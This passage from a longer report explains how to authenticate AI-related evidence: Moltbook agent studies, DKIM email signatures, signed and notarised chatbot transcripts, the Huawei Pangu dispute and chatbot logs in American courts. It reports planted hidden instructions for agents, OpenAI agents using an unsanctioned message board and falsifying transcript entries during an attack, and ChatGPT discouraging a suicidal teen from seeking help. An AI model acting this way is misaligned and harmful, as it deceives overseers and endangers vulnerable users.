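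These percentages are fragile. Li's first version, dated five days earlier, gave 26.5% autonomous and 36.8% human-influenced. Li then extended the period, required more posts per author and excluded comments from the timing. Li acknowledges having no posts of known authorship to test the method on. Irregular timing can also have other causes, such as someone switching off a computer at night.

Li's main supporting evidence comes from the period after Moltbook went offline and every agent had to log in again. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-influenced agents returned first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that the regular agents resumed before human operators re-engaged. The 36.9% figure also matches the results in the paper's first version, not the revised ones. The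 length of the outage is uncertain too, since Li calls it 44 hours but gives start and end times almost 68 hours apart. The study supports the broad claim that people influenced many of the agents, but it doesn't establish a precise share.

*Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that nobody can be sure whether an agent wrote a given post on its own, because its owner could have privately told it what to write and readers never see those instructions. If an agent responds to a news event faster than a person could type an instruction, it probably acted alone, but a slower response doesn't show whether it was instructed.

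Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, used timestamps accurate to a fraction of a second to identify three agents whose activity, she argues, rules out a human controlling them. This is good evidence that software was producing the posts as they appeared, but weaker evidence of how much the owners had shaped the agents beforehand.

### What was genuine

Machines really did write much of Moltbook. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days. Half the posts that drew a comment got their first one within about 34 seconds, a pace people could not have kept up across so many posts without software. Alexander connected his own agent to the site, and its posts read much like the others. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, he also confirmed that a tweet mentioned in one agent's story existed.

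Some of the harm was real. Brach and colleagues found that agents had published passwords and other access credentials on Moltbook, where search engines could index them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people got around the site's agent verification to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for agents to follow.

The alarming posts were unrepresentative, whether people or AI agents wrote them. Brach and colleagues used software to classify the emotion in each post and found that anger was the main emotion in only 63, or 0.03%, while two-thirds were neutral. A language model can also write about escaping human observers without secretly planning to do so. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) points out that models learn from science fiction and from human forums, where people often ask to talk in private.

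Alexander suggests judging such posts by their causes and effects. If an agent complains about a cryptocurrency project, one can check whether it has such a project and whether it later avoids similar work. The test is useful because it does not depend on the agent's sincerity. The unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents used in the Hugging Face attack passes easily, since Hugging Face's own logs recorded the consequences.

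### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Once the Moltbook fakes were known, some people dismissed the whole site. The Daily Dot reproduced a post on X in which a user claimed that "everything on moltbook is fake" and that it was just humans posting. He had shown that he could make his own bot publish a plan to overthrow humanity. This proved that one such post could be staged, but gave no evidence about the hundreds of thousands of others.

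Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) largely endorses the theory that, as AI content becomes easy to make and hard to detect, the only rational response to anything online will be "bewildered disbelief". The illustrative calculation also raises this concern, because a genuine source with only a long document now leaves the reporter 20% confident, just as a hoaxer does.

People accused of wrongdoing can take advantage of that doubt, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. Tesla tried something similar after a fatal crash. The driver's family wanted to question Elon Musk about a recorded 2016 interview in which he said that two Tesla models could already drive themselves more safely than a person. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recording was authentic and argued that Musk, like many public figures, was a frequent target of deepfakes. Reuters reported in April 2023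 that the judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. Many people had watched Musk make the remarks on stage at a conference, whereas a leaked memo or chat transcript seldom has witnesses.

Research on politicians suggests that such denials can work. For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who were shown reports of real political scandals and then invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent. It worked against written reports but had little effect when people saw video. Video may offer less protection now, because the experiments took place before convincing AI video became cheap to make. The experiments measured voters' support in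 a survey, so they do not show how often a false denial would persuade an editor or a judge. Most evidence about AI models is text, which is the kind the false denials worked against.

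## How a record is proved genuine: the Biden laptop emails and Huawei's Pangu model

Reporters can sometimes authenticate a record even when they distrust the person who supplied it. In 2021 the Washington Post obtained a portable hard drive that supposedly held data from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of President Joe Biden. The drive came from a conservative political researcher who had once worked for Stephen Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Democrats had suggested that someone had manipulated the laptop's contents and that the Russian government might have planted misinformation on it.

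The Washington Post gave the drive to Matt Green, a cryptologist at Johns Hopkins University, and Jake Williams, a security expert at the research group IANS. The paper's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) reports that they worked independently and agreed that nearly 22,000 of the nearly 129,000 emails were authentic. They verified these emails using a system that mail companies had built to fight spam.

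### How a mail server signs a message

The system is called DomainKeys Identified Mail, or DKIM. A company such as Google holds two matching keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps one secret and publishes the other in the internet's directory of domain names. When a customer sends an email, Google's server computes a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint of the text. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. The server uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which it puts in the header, a part of the email that most people never see. The receiving server computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If anyone has altered the signed text, the check fails.

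The signature stays in the header after delivery, so anyone with the email and the right public key can repeat the check years later. Green's 2020 blog post *Ok Google* explains that people routinely archive old public keys. In October 2020, the security researcher Robert Graham used one to verify a 2015 email from the laptop. The Washington Examiner's *Cybersecurity expert says Hunter Biden email about former VP meeting Burisma official* quotes him as saying that the original reporters "could and should have verified" the emails this way.

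The email Graham checked was about a meeting between Joe Biden, then vice-president, and an official of the Ukrainian gas company Burisma. The signature shows that Google's servers sent that text from the sender's account. Someone else with the password could have typed it, and the account's owner could have been mistaken or lying about the meeting.

Anyone who cracks a signing key can also forge signatures with it. In 2012 the mathematician Zachary Harris cracked the short key that Google was then using and forged signed emails that appeared to come from the company's founders. Virus Bulletin's *Weak cryptography keys allow others to add valid DKIM signatures* (2012) gives the time needed as under 72 hours. Google switched to longer keys, and signatures made before the switch deserve less trust.

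Green wants to abolish the kind of proof he later used for the Post. He argues in his blog post that DKIM helps blackmailers as much as journalists, because it lets a thief prove that stolen emails are real. He wants Google to publish its old secret keys so that anyone could forge an old email and an old signature would prove almost nothing.

### The emails nobody could verify

About 107,000 emails on the drive remained unverified, but they could still be genuine. Mail companies don't have to sign messages, a mailing list that adds a line at the bottom can break a signature, and some of the old public keys needed to check signatures are hard to find.

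Green and Williams found no clear evidence of tampering, but they could not rule it out. People had handled the drive over the years in ways that damaged files the experts needed. Williams wrote that "several key pieces of evidence useful in discovering tampering were not available". The data had also passed through many hands, and every person who held a copy had a chance to add, delete or overwrite files. According to the Washington Examiner, the owner of a Delaware repair shop gave the laptop material to the FBI and a copy to Donald Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani, who shared it with the New York Post.

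CBS News later commissioned a review of another copy, and Snopes (2022) reports that the examiners found no evidence of inauthentic additions. This supports the authenticity of the original data, but it does not rule out changes to the drive the Post received.

DKIM authenticates each message separately, so it could not make up for the broken chain of custody. If someone had deleted half the emails, the signatures on the rest would still have been valid. A genuine email copied onto the drive from elsewhere would also have passed the check. The Post therefore also looked for outside confirmation. Swedish government records confirmed emails about office space that Hunter Biden had rented, and bank documents obtained by Senate investigators supported others.

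### Dating a transcript

Most AI chats have no equivalent of the DKIM signature. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that existing platforms offer no reliable way to verify what a model wrote, in what context and when. People can edit exported text. Users can also change an earlier prompt, request a new answer or delete messages, so a single conversation may have several versions.

The simplest remedy is to timestamp the transcript. Its holder computes a hash of the file and sends only the hash to a timestamping service. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check it against the signed one to confirm that this exact file existed by that date.

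A timestamp is useful when the dispute is about whether a file was changed later. Meta removed parts of its chatbot rules after Reuters asked about them, and a reporter who had timestamped the leaked copy beforehand could prove that its text predated the questions. A timestamp does not show where a file came from, so the food-delivery hoaxer could have timestamped his fake paper. American courts let a qualified person certify a digital copy by its hash.

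### A link on the company's website

Chat services commonly let users create a public link to a conversation. The company hosts the page, so the user cannot alter the model's answer as easily as in a screenshot. The link shows that the company's website presents the text as a conversation with its model, but it does not show hidden instructions or answers that the user discarded before sharing.

The company also controls the page and can change or remove it. Xing and colleagues warn that a server could replace, reorder or omit parts of what the user meant to share. This risk matters most when the company itself is accused of wrongdoing. A reporter who receives such a link should save the page in an independent web archive before contacting the company.

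### Answers signed by the company

AI companies could sign answers much as mail servers sign emails. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that the company sign a hash of the request together with a hash of the response. If a user then paired a shocking answer with a more innocent question, the signature check would fail. When an answer arrives in pieces, the design links their hashes, so the check also reveals whether someone has cut off the end.

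Guan acknowledges that the signature would not prove that an answer is true, that the company added no hidden prompt or that it ran a particular set of weights. A dishonest company could sign anything. An agent could also falsify entries in a transcript, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack, and the company's later signature would still be valid.

Xing and colleagues' design does more to show whether a record is complete. The user and the company would both sign a hash that summarises every conversation in the account, including alternative versions. If a conversation were deleted, a court that received the whole account could see that something was missing. But a user who shared only an excerpt could still leave out awkward parts. A prototype of the design added 0.9% to the storage needed for a typical 21 KB of text.

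A few smaller services already sign their answers. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature that covers the network's number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined "with no separators". On that description, a user could move the last words of his prompt to the start of the model's answer, and the signature would still match. The company's claim that the signature proves the prompt and output are authentic is therefore too strong.

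RedPill, a service that passes requests on to other providers' models, signs a receipt for each response. It relies on secure enclaves, sealed parts of a computer that are meant to stop even the machine's operator from interfering. NanoGPT, which resells access to RedPill, says it adapts each request before forwarding it, so the receipt covers NanoGPT's version and not the customer's. In NanoGPT's tests, receipts disappeared from RedPill within a day, so a customer who needed proof a week later would have to have saved the receipt already. As of 19 November 2026, NanoGPT had also paused eight listings, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, because the enclaves were awaiting independent verification.

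None of this helps someone with a disputed chat from ChatGPT or Claude. There is also no common standard for proving what happened when a model answered. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft technical specification published in March, proposes one for regulated industries, based on signed receipts.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required AI companies to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting that duty. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July.

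The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires signed metadata, meaning information attached to a file, for images, audio and any text in a format that can carry it. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the code accepts an invisible watermark alone for it, and exempts very short passages. The code lets companies decide whether to keep a log of their output for later comparison.

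The rule on detection is the most useful part for reporters. Companies that sign the code must give news organisations and fact-checkers free access to a detector, and must let them download a signed result with a timestamp and a hash of the text they submitted. A newspaper could then get written evidence from a company's own system that a leaked transcript carries the company's watermark. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, notes that checkers now have to try each company's detector in turn, and that the code sets a deadline of 2 February 2027 for fixing this.

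A watermark is weaker evidence than a signature. It does not reveal the prompt, and it cannot guarantee that the wording is unchanged. Under the code, watermarks should survive editing, so they may also survive a forger's changes.

### Why a secure connection proves nothing to others

When someone uses an AI service, the browser normally encrypts the conversation with a protocol called TLS. This assures the user that the answers come from the company's server, but the user cannot use it to prove that to anyone else. At the start of the session, the browser and the server agree on shared secret keys, which they use to attach a checksum to each message so that the other side can detect tampering. Because the user has the same keys as the server, he can write a false answer and compute a valid checksum for it. TLSNotary's *FAQ* gives this as the reason the checksum does not convince a third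 party. DKIM avoids the problem because only the mail company holds the key that makes the signature.

TLSNotary, an Ethereum Foundation project, uses a second computer as a notary. The user's computer and the notary's jointly operate the user's side of the connection to the website, and neither can complete the session alone. Of the two, only the user sees the text. At the end, the notary signs a sealed summary of the session. The user can then reveal chosen parts to a reader, who checks the notary's signature and the website's certificate.

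The result proves that a named website sent that text during that session. The user may have blacked out a password, or the instruction that explains the answer, so a reader should ask what is missing. A user and a notary could also conspire to forge a session, but a newspaper can remove that risk by acting as the notary itself. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) describes another system that lets users prove where web data came from without any change to the website.

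A user who did not notarise the original chat may still be able to open the saved conversation in a notarised session. That would prove only that the company's server presented the text as part of the conversation at the time of that session, but the proof would survive if the company later deleted the conversation.

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) tested notarised sessions with several commercial models in *VET Your Agent*. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds to answer directly and about 2.5 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message the notarised answer took 6.6 seconds, because the software resends the whole conversation each time. The team's own notary could handle 64 KB in each direction, or roughly 10,000 words, so it could not notarise an agent transcript millions of word fragments long.

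The team reached OpenAI's GPT-4o through RedPill, so notarising that session proves only what RedPill sent. A reader would still have to trust RedPill about which model wrote it.

| Method | Who could still fake a record | Use with AI services in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash with a timestamp | Whoever made the file | Open to anyone, without the AI company's help |
| Link on the company's site | The company | Common on chat services |
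| Signed answer | The company, or someone who stole its key | A few smaller services |
| Text watermark | Someone who edits marked text | Accepted under the EU code, except for very short text |
| Notarised session | The company, or a user and notary together | Public notaries exist; researchers have tested commercial models |

### Running the prompt again

A reporter can also try the disputed prompt on the same model. If the behaviour recurs, it matters much less whether the original screenshot is genuine, because the reporter now has his own record. If the behaviour does not recur, the screenshot may still be genuine.

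As with the hypothetical screenshot, if a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, the chance that none of *n* runs shows the behaviour is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs enough runs to bring that figure down to 5%. This takes 299 runs for a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, and almost 3,000 for one that occurs once in a thousand runs. With only 20 runs, a tester has an 18% chance of seeing the behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs.

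When no run reproduces the behaviour, the same formula gives an upper bound on its rate. The 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which *n* misses in a row would have a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 runs without a hit, the true rate is probably below 1%, and after 1,000 it is probably below 0.3%, but no number of runs brings the bound to zero.

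These figures apply only to the version tested. If someone took a screenshot on Tuesday and the company updated the model on Wednesday, 299 clean runs on Friday provide almost no evidence about Tuesday's model, and another 3,000 would not help. If the company has withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, nobody outside the company can run the test. A reporter should therefore run the prompt before asking the company for comment, and record the date and exact version.

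Testers must also make sure they are using the right model. Guan cites an audit that found 187 research papers had used 17 unofficial services claiming to provide access to well-known models. About 46% of the connections the auditors evaluated failed a check of the model's identity.

### The Pangu accusation

Outsiders can examine a downloadable model's weights as well as its answers. In July 2025 this led to an accusation of copying against Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The accusation did not suggest that its Pangu model was dangerous.

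Huawei released the weights of a model called Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper online. The group claimed an "extraordinary correlation" between Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B, a model from Huawei's rival Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI inferred that Huawei had adapted Alibaba's model instead of training its own from scratch.

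A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains four large tables of numbers that control attention, the process by which the model decides which earlier words to draw on. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), the HonestAGI paper, calculated the standard deviation of each table, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread. A model with 48 layers gives 48 values for each type of table, which form a curve from the first layer to the last. The paper rescaled the curves and compared their shapes using the Pearson correlation, where 1 means that the shapes match exactly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. When two models had different numbers of layers, it estimated intermediate values so that the curves had the same length.

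The correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* says correlations between similar models usually don't exceed 0.7.

That gap is suspicious, but the method has serious weaknesses. It reduces billions of numbers to a few short curves, and two curves that both rise steadily will correlate strongly even if nobody copied anything. Similar designs and training methods might also produce similar curves. Neighbouring layers may resemble each other, so the 48 values may provide less evidence than 48 independent measurements. The paper lists only 14 models, including eight from the main Qwen series, which leaves few unrelated pairs for judging how unusual 0.927 is. The authors were anonymous, so nobody could question them, and the analysis was deleted from GitHub, though The Decoder found a copy in a web archive.

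A self-described Huawei employee also alleged, in an anonymous post on GitHub, that one of Huawei's teams had repeatedly taken weights from competitors, first from Qwen 2.5 and then from DeepSeek-V3. The writer said colleagues had described the team trying to "wash away the Qwen watermark", partly by training on bad data. This is second-hand testimony from someone whose employment at Huawei nobody has publicly confirmed. If the writer had read HonestAGI's paper, the allegation about Qwen does not independently support the paper. The allegation about DeepSeek is more useful, because anyone with the weights of both models could test it.

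Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that it was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the relevant rules. Shared code does not settle the matter, because code defines a model's structure and the disputed similarity is in the numbers that training produced. Copies saved early in training would be much better evidence, because they would show whether Pangu started from random numbers or from Alibaba's.

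Even without those copies, outsiders can check the accusation themselves rather than trust either an anonymous accuser or a company's denial. They can download both models, repeat HonestAGI's calculation and run it on many pairs of unrelated models to see how often a correlation above 0.9 occurs. If the tables have the same dimensions, they can also compare them number by number.

Public weights would help with a disputed transcript too. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a tester with the weights and the full prompt can calculate how likely the disputed answer was, without running the prompt thousands of times. If the model gives each word of a 20-word answer a probability of 70%, the chance of that exact answer is about one in 1,250. If the disputed answer has a probability of one in a trillion, when the model's usual answers of that length are around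 one in a thousand, the text probably came from a different prompt, another model or a forger.

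## Chatbot logs in American courts

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best-known American lawsuit over a chatbot's output, both sides had the chat logs from the start. They disagree about how much of the logs a reader must see to judge the conversations fairly.

### The family's copy and the company's answer

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents searched his phone, expecting to find an explanation in his text messages or social media, and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. They printed more than 3,000 pages without needing anyone's permission, because the app still showed his history.

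Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* (Duffy, 2025) quotes the complaint's claim that ChatGPT had presented itself as "the only confidant who understood Adam". In one exchange, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT told him not to. According to the complaint, ChatGPT also offered to draft his suicide note.

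Besides quotations, the complaint includes totals. It says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the argument based on these totals, that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations and chose not to. The flags would be evidence of what the company knew if its live system raised them at the time, but only of what it could have detected if the family's lawyers later ran their own copy of the messages through OpenAI's public moderation tool.

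OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It said that in the full history, ChatGPT told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and Adam described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used ChatGPT. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of the conversation.

Both descriptions of the log can be accurate. A hundred referrals in 3,000 pages is about one every 30 pages, and their value depends on what ChatGPT wrote in between. Neither side's total shows whether ChatGPT kept directing him to help in the final weeks, which is what matters most to a reader. The public cannot check this because OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal.

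Other families have had more trouble getting the chat logs. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, and the police took his devices to investigate. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that his family said they then heard nothing for three months. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, some of which he had posted online. Her estate alleges in its complaint that OpenAI refused to provide the full chat history.

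In early 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate Raine with other suits against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 of them. Coordination lets one judge decide shared questions of evidence and law, but each family must still prove its own case. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by proving a defect, without proving that OpenAI was careless.

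A federal judge in Florida had already faced that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who died after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its output expressed. Her ruling does not bind a California court. Character.AI and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the chat logs.

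### A user's intent and a product's danger

Prosecutors also use chat logs, usually to show what a person was thinking. In October 2025 the federal government charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting the blaze that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Prosecutors cited his ChatGPT history, including his request for a picture of people fleeing a burning forest and his question about whether someone is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. The case does not depend on whether ChatGPT responded appropriately. Rinderknecht pleaded not guilty.

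Such conversations may be less private than users assume. In February 2026, the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude about his case. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy did not promise confidentiality.

| | Log offered to show a user's intent | Log offered to show a dangerous product |
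|---|---|---|
| Words that matter most | The user's | The model's |
| Facts needed from outside the log | Who was typing, and what they did next | Model version, hidden instructions, what the company knew |
| What one conversation can prove | A great deal, if it fits the person's actions | That the model can respond this way, but not how often |
| Common attack | It was fiction, curiosity or someone else typing | The user provoked it, or the excerpt omits warnings |

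In Raine, both sides rely on the same chat logs. The family uses ChatGPT's messages to show that its design was defective, while OpenAI uses Adam's messages to argue that his crisis began before he used ChatGPT and that he got around its safeguards.

### Getting a log admitted

Federal trials follow the Federal Rules of Evidence. Raine is in a state court, which applies California's Evidence Code, but the questions about evidence are much the same. Suppose a family brings a similar suit in federal court and offers a printed conversation as evidence.

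The family must first show that the log is relevant, meaning that it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. A conversation between the person who died and the chatbot easily meets this standard. A stranger's conversation is easier to challenge, because courts in product cases usually require other incidents to be substantially similar to the one at issue. The company can also argue under Rule 403 that the log would inflame or mislead jurors far more than it would inform them. A transcript from the Anthropic blackmail test would probably fail on both grounds in a suicide case.

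If the family offers only the worst pages of the chat history, Rule 106 lets the company insist that the jury see, at the same time, any other part that fairness requires. The rule addresses the same problem OpenAI raised when it complained about selective quotation. It does not help a company that has deleted the rest of the history.

The log must next be authenticated, which under Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the printout genuine. A parent can testify to finding the conversation on the phone. The company can point out that other people handled the phone, that the user may have deleted messages, or that the family printed an edited copy. These objections often reduce the weight of the log without keeping it out of evidence. If the company produced the log from its own servers, it will struggle to deny that the log is genuine.

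Rule 901(b)(9) offers another way to authenticate a chat log, with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Here, an accurate result means a correct record of what the chatbot wrote, even though the chatbot's answer may be wrong. An engineer could explain how the server saves each message, and an opponent could look for outages, missing entries or mismatched clocks. American federal courts ask for some evidence that the system works, whereas English courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly.

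Some lawyers want to abolish Rule 901(b)(9) because it confuses whether a record is genuine with whether it is reliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay examining federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, notes an official warning that abolition could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

Since 2017, a written certificate has been able to replace a live witness in authenticating an electronic record. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify that a system produced the record by a reliable process, and Rule 902(14) lets one certify that a digital copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. Neither certificate establishes that the record's contents are true. The party offering the record must give the other side advance notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. An opponent can attack the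 certifier's qualifications or show that someone changed the file before it was copied.

### Whether a chatbot's words are hearsay

Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement offered as proof that its content is true. Judges generally exclude it, subject to many exceptions, because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. The federal rules define a statement as something a person says, writes or does, so text that a machine generates by itself is not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to map coordinates generated by Google Earth.

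A chatbot's replies should fall outside the hearsay rule for the same reason. The family can also argue more simply that it is offering the replies to show what the chatbot told the user, so it doesn't matter whether they were true.

A user's messages are a person's statements, so they can be hearsay. The rules do not count them as hearsay when prosecutors offer them against the defendant who wrote them. When the user has died, his messages can show how he felt as he wrote them. The federal rules make it harder to use them to prove what had happened to him or how he had felt years earlier, which is a problem for a company that wants to show that his crisis began before he used its product. California's code allows more evidence about past feelings when the writer has died.

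If an employee writes that she deleted files to hide a mistake, the opposing side can often use her words against her employer as if the company had said them. The law calls such an employee an "agent", but it uses the word to mean a person. If an AI agent wrote that it had deleted files, a court would probably admit the message as a machine's output and leave the jury to decide how much weight to give it.

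### When a log needs an expert

Jurors can read a conversation without help, but they need expert testimony to determine whether the chatbot contributed to a death or why the model responded as it did. Under Rule 702, the party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. This is a stricter standard than the one for authenticating the log.

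The company will dispute whether the expert's tests apply to the conversation. A psychiatrist who has read only the family's excerpts lacks sufficient facts. A computer scientist who ran the same prompts on a newer model, or used a blank account when the user had months of stored history, tested a different system. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from ChatGPT in February 2026, so an expert could no longer reproduce the behaviour there. Discovery rules let a party ask to test or sample the other side's electronic data as well as copy it. A plaintiff could therefore ask the judge to order access to a preserved version of the model, just as experts in other cases have examined a company's source code.

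### The proposed rule on AI output

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, not software. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, worries that someone could run a facial recognition program and testify to the match without knowing how the program works. Its proposed Rule 707 would hold the output of such programs to Rule 702's standards even when no expert presents it.

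The draft rule drew more than 70 written comments. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already offer AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

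*Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposed rule dealt with speculative problems. The American Bar Association also called the proposed rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected to the phrase "machine-generated", which, taken literally, would include any computer printout. That objection was sound, and the committee's revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead. The claim of redundancy is weaker, because although a judge could apply Rule 702 by analogy to software that no expert vouches for, its text does not clearly require this.

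The revision would also require notice to the other side and, except in unusual circumstances, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. The draft note says judges should usually exclude a result when nobody can explain how the system reached it. An expert could overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and presenting studies that show a low error rate. Nobody can fully explain a large language model's answers, so whether a judge admits them would depend mostly on the error rate. The note also tells judges to ask whether anyone independent of the developer has tested the system and whether the other side can get access to it.

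Rule 707 would have little effect on a case like Raine, because the family does not offer ChatGPT's replies as expert opinion. It would matter more when AI is used to analyze logs. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in used AI to label hundreds of agents' transcripts, and one of the models tended to label misconduct too leniently. If a party offered labels like those without an expert, Rule 707 would require the party to prove that the labels were reliable.

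The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule and to consult technical experts in the autumn. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee revived the rule soon, it would take years to come into force because, as the law firm Baker Botts explains, a rule must pass through several bodies, including the Supreme Court and Congress. On the usual timetable, a draft published for comment in August 2027 would take effect in December 2029.

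### The draft rule on fabricated evidence

The committee has a second draft, Rule 901(c), for evidence that someone may have faked with generative AI. A party that alleges a fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that the item is fake. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic, which is a stricter test than the ordinary one.

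The case for the draft is that anyone can now make a convincing fake, and an honest witness may vouch for one by mistake. Its first step also stops lawyers from calling evidence a deepfake without any support, as Tesla's lawyers did with a recorded interview of Elon Musk. The case against it is that the problem has hardly appeared in court, with only 15 judges who answered a federal survey saying they had dealt with a deepfake issue. Judges also have other ways to stop a baseless attack. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

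The committee plans to keep the draft ready and adopt it only if the existing rules prove inadequate. That is reasonable for video, but the draft is poorly suited to chat logs. It covers only items fabricated by generative AI, so a screenshot faked by editing a web page by hand would still have to meet only the lower standard. It would also be easier for a company to use than for a family. OpenAI could answer a forged screenshot with its own server records, but a family that suspected those records were false would seldom have enough evidence to make the judge investigate.

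### The order for 20 million conversations

The largest known disclosure of chatbot logs came from a copyright dispute. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and they wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million conversations from the tens of billions it held, with identifying details removed. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

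Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs in November 2025. In December she refused to reconsider because the company had raised no new facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) called the conversations OpenAI had wanted to hand over "cherry-picked".

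The publishers also needed the conversations that contained none of their content. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles was fair, and Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that these logs could bear on that defence. They are also needed to calculate how often copying occurs. If a search found 500 conversations that copied an article, the publishers would need the full sample to know whether that was 500 out of 1,000 or out of 20 million. If the 20 million conversations are a random sample, a response that occurs in one conversation in a million should appear about 20 times. If it never appears, its true rate is probably below one in 6.6 million.

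A similar sample would be valuable in a case about dangerous responses, because a keyword search would miss a user who never typed the word "suicide". But Adam Raine's conversations lasted for months, and a random sample of single chats might include one of his and none of the rest.

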